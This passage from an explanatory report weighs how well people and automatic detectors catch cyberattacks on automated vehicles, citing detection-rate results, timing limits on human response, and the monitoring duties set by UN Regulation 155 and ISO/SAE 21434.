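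A remote operator can read a patched stop sign as easily as a passenger can if the video is genuine. Zhang, Mao and Feng (2026), in *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks*, describe how an attacker could insert false data between the vehicle and the operator. Encrypting all of the video could add delay, so they embed a small encrypted record in the video frames, including a sequence number, the time and the vehicle's position, which the operator's system can check for inconsistencies. They tried the system in a real drive but report no detection rate for false data. The record would not reveal an attack on the camera itself, because the vehicle would add it to images that were already wrong.

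### What machines detect, and how soon

The same project tested a detector that monitors vehicles from the roadside. It predicts how a car would normally merge into a roundabout, then compares that prediction with what the car does. The detector does not need data from the car, so an attacker who has compromised the car cannot fool it just by falsifying those data.

Zhang, Mao and Feng used 278 pairs of real vehicle paths from a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to simulate two attacks on the merging car. One delayed the car's camera software so much that it failed to detect other vehicles, and the other disrupted the wireless messages the car received. The researchers used only attacks that brought the vehicles within half a second of a collision. The table gives the results when the detector ran in real time.

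| Simulated attack | Attacks missed | False alerts | Mean time to detection | Mean time until a collision was less than 0.5 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed camera software | 2 of 38 | 1 of 37 | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| Disrupted messages | 2 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 2.6 s | 3.0 s |

These rates look much better than those of people in most of the experiments, but the test set was small. With one false alert in 37 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to about 14 per cent. About half of the cases contained an attack, whereas almost none would on the road. If there were one attack in every 10,000 merges, a false-alert rate of 2.7 per cent would mean that only about one alert in 286 was correct.

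The department's summary, *A Cybersecurity-Enhanced Connected and Automated Vehicle System Achieved up to 96 Percent* (2026), also mentions "real-world roundabout data" in its full title. The vehicle paths were real, but nobody attacked the vehicles, and the result comes from one kind of manoeuvre at one place. The detector would miss an attack that left the driving looking normal, such as false route guidance.

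Timing matters more to whether a person can help. On average, the detector gave 1.4 seconds' notice of the delayed-camera attack and 0.4 seconds' of the message attack. In Ban and Jeon's simulator, people with nothing else to do took an average of 3.79 seconds to press a pedal after a message. A person could not respond in the time the detector gave, though an automatic brake might.

Zhang, Mao and Feng still suggest that future systems could have people verify suspected attacks in real time, or have the car ask a person to intervene. Based on their timings, a person's response would probably come too late for the attacks they tested. Human checks could work for decisions that take longer, such as whether a stopped car should set off again or whether to warn other drivers approaching the roundabout.

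Detectors inside the vehicle look for other signs of tampering. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) developed one in *AD2* that compares images across three overlapping cameras and over time. They propose that it could trigger an alarm or stop the car safely. In their simulations, attacks that blurred or distorted the images, or added false objects, reduced the driving scores of two end-to-end systems by up to 99 per cent. They report that their detector was more accurate and needed less computing than existing ones.

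A person inside the car cannot see its camera images and might notice such an attack only when the car swerved. However, a person could see stickers on a stop sign through the windscreen, while a detector that relies on inconsistency could miss them because they look the same to every camera and from one moment to the next. People are therefore most useful for catching attacks that change how the car interprets a sign or signal.

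### Using people's reactions as a signal

A car could also infer that something is wrong from how people react, without asking them. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a method that sorts driving situations into safe, low-risk and high-risk using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the passenger's brain activity through sensors on the head. The researchers suggest using the result to support alarms or driving decisions, but did not test either use.

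This approach might save the time a passenger needs to press a button, and it would work in a car without controls. But the study used ordinary hazards, such as a vehicle cutting in. A passenger's alarm at these may look the same as alarm at an attack, and a passenger who has noticed nothing gives no signal.

Reactions from several people would be stronger evidence of an attack than one person's. Suppose drivers brake unexpectedly at a junction in 80 per cent of attacks and 5 per cent of other situations. One driver's braking multiplies the odds of an attack by 16, and three drivers' braking multiplies them by 4,096 if their reactions are independent. If one situation in 10,000 is an attack, braking by all three would raise the chance of an attack to about 29 per cent. The reactions are often not independent, because something like a fallen branch would also make all three drivers brake.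 Their braking would still be a good reason to inspect the junction.

### What the regulation and the standard require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), as amended to 10 January 2025, makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new vehicle types in countries that apply it. Manufacturers must have processes to detect and respond to attacks, and must monitor for them continually, including on vehicles already on the road. Each vehicle type must also have measures to detect and prevent attacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring and provide data for investigating attacks.

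At least once a year, manufacturers must report the results of their monitoring, including relevant information on new attacks, to the approval authority or its technical service. If the reporting or the response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system.

The regulation sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false-alert rate or time limit for detecting an attack in progress. It also doesn't require manufacturers to tell a vehicle's occupants about a suspected attack. A manufacturer could detect an attack from vehicle records, respond to it and report it to the authority without the occupants finding out.

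The regulation's list of threats describes people as a way in for attackers. One entry covers tricking an owner, operator or maintenance engineer into loading malicious software. The list does not mention that occupants could detect attacks. It also does not name altered road signs, although manufacturers must assess other relevant risks and the vehicle's interactions with external systems.

ISO/SAE 21434 is an engineering standard for managing cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* states that the requirements of UN Regulation 155 map closely onto it. The standard covers processes, including monitoring and responding to incidents, but does not prescribe particular technologies. It therefore does not specify whether a car should have an attack display, what the display should show or how often it may be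 wrong.

### How far to rely on people

The best argument for relying on people is that some are already watching. Level 2 drivers have to look out for ordinary hazards, so catching an occasional attack takes little extra effort. They can also respond to an attack that no detector's designer anticipated, even if they don't understand it.

Those advantages do not justify asking someone to watch solely for attacks. With the values in the first example, monitoring saves about 0.03C per situation, or 0.9C an hour. If a needless intervention wastes five minutes, an hour of watching saves about four and a half minutes. A Level 3 user who could otherwise spend that hour reading would give up far more than they gained.

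People's limits also make them a poor substitute for automatic protection. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert warned that relying on constant human fallback creates hazards because attention naturally declines. The expert suggested either depending less on the driver or monitoring and managing the driver's engagement. Neither would help a driver whose brakes no longer respond, or a person who gets less than two seconds' notice.

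A driver can be useful without catching every attack, as the break-even test shows, but only if the car has adequate protection of its own. A manufacturer that relied on an 80 per cent hit rate measured in an experiment could leave out a safeguard, then find that drivers on real roads catch far fewer attacks.

Monitoring is worth much more when there is a specific reason to expect an attack. If one situation in 1,000 involved an attack, perhaps on a road where investigators had just found several altered signs, an hour of watching would be worth about 22C, or nearly two hours at five minutes per needless intervention. A message could ask Level 3 users to watch the signs on that road for the next ten minutes. They would then know what to look for, and watching briefly would take much less effort than permanent vigilance.
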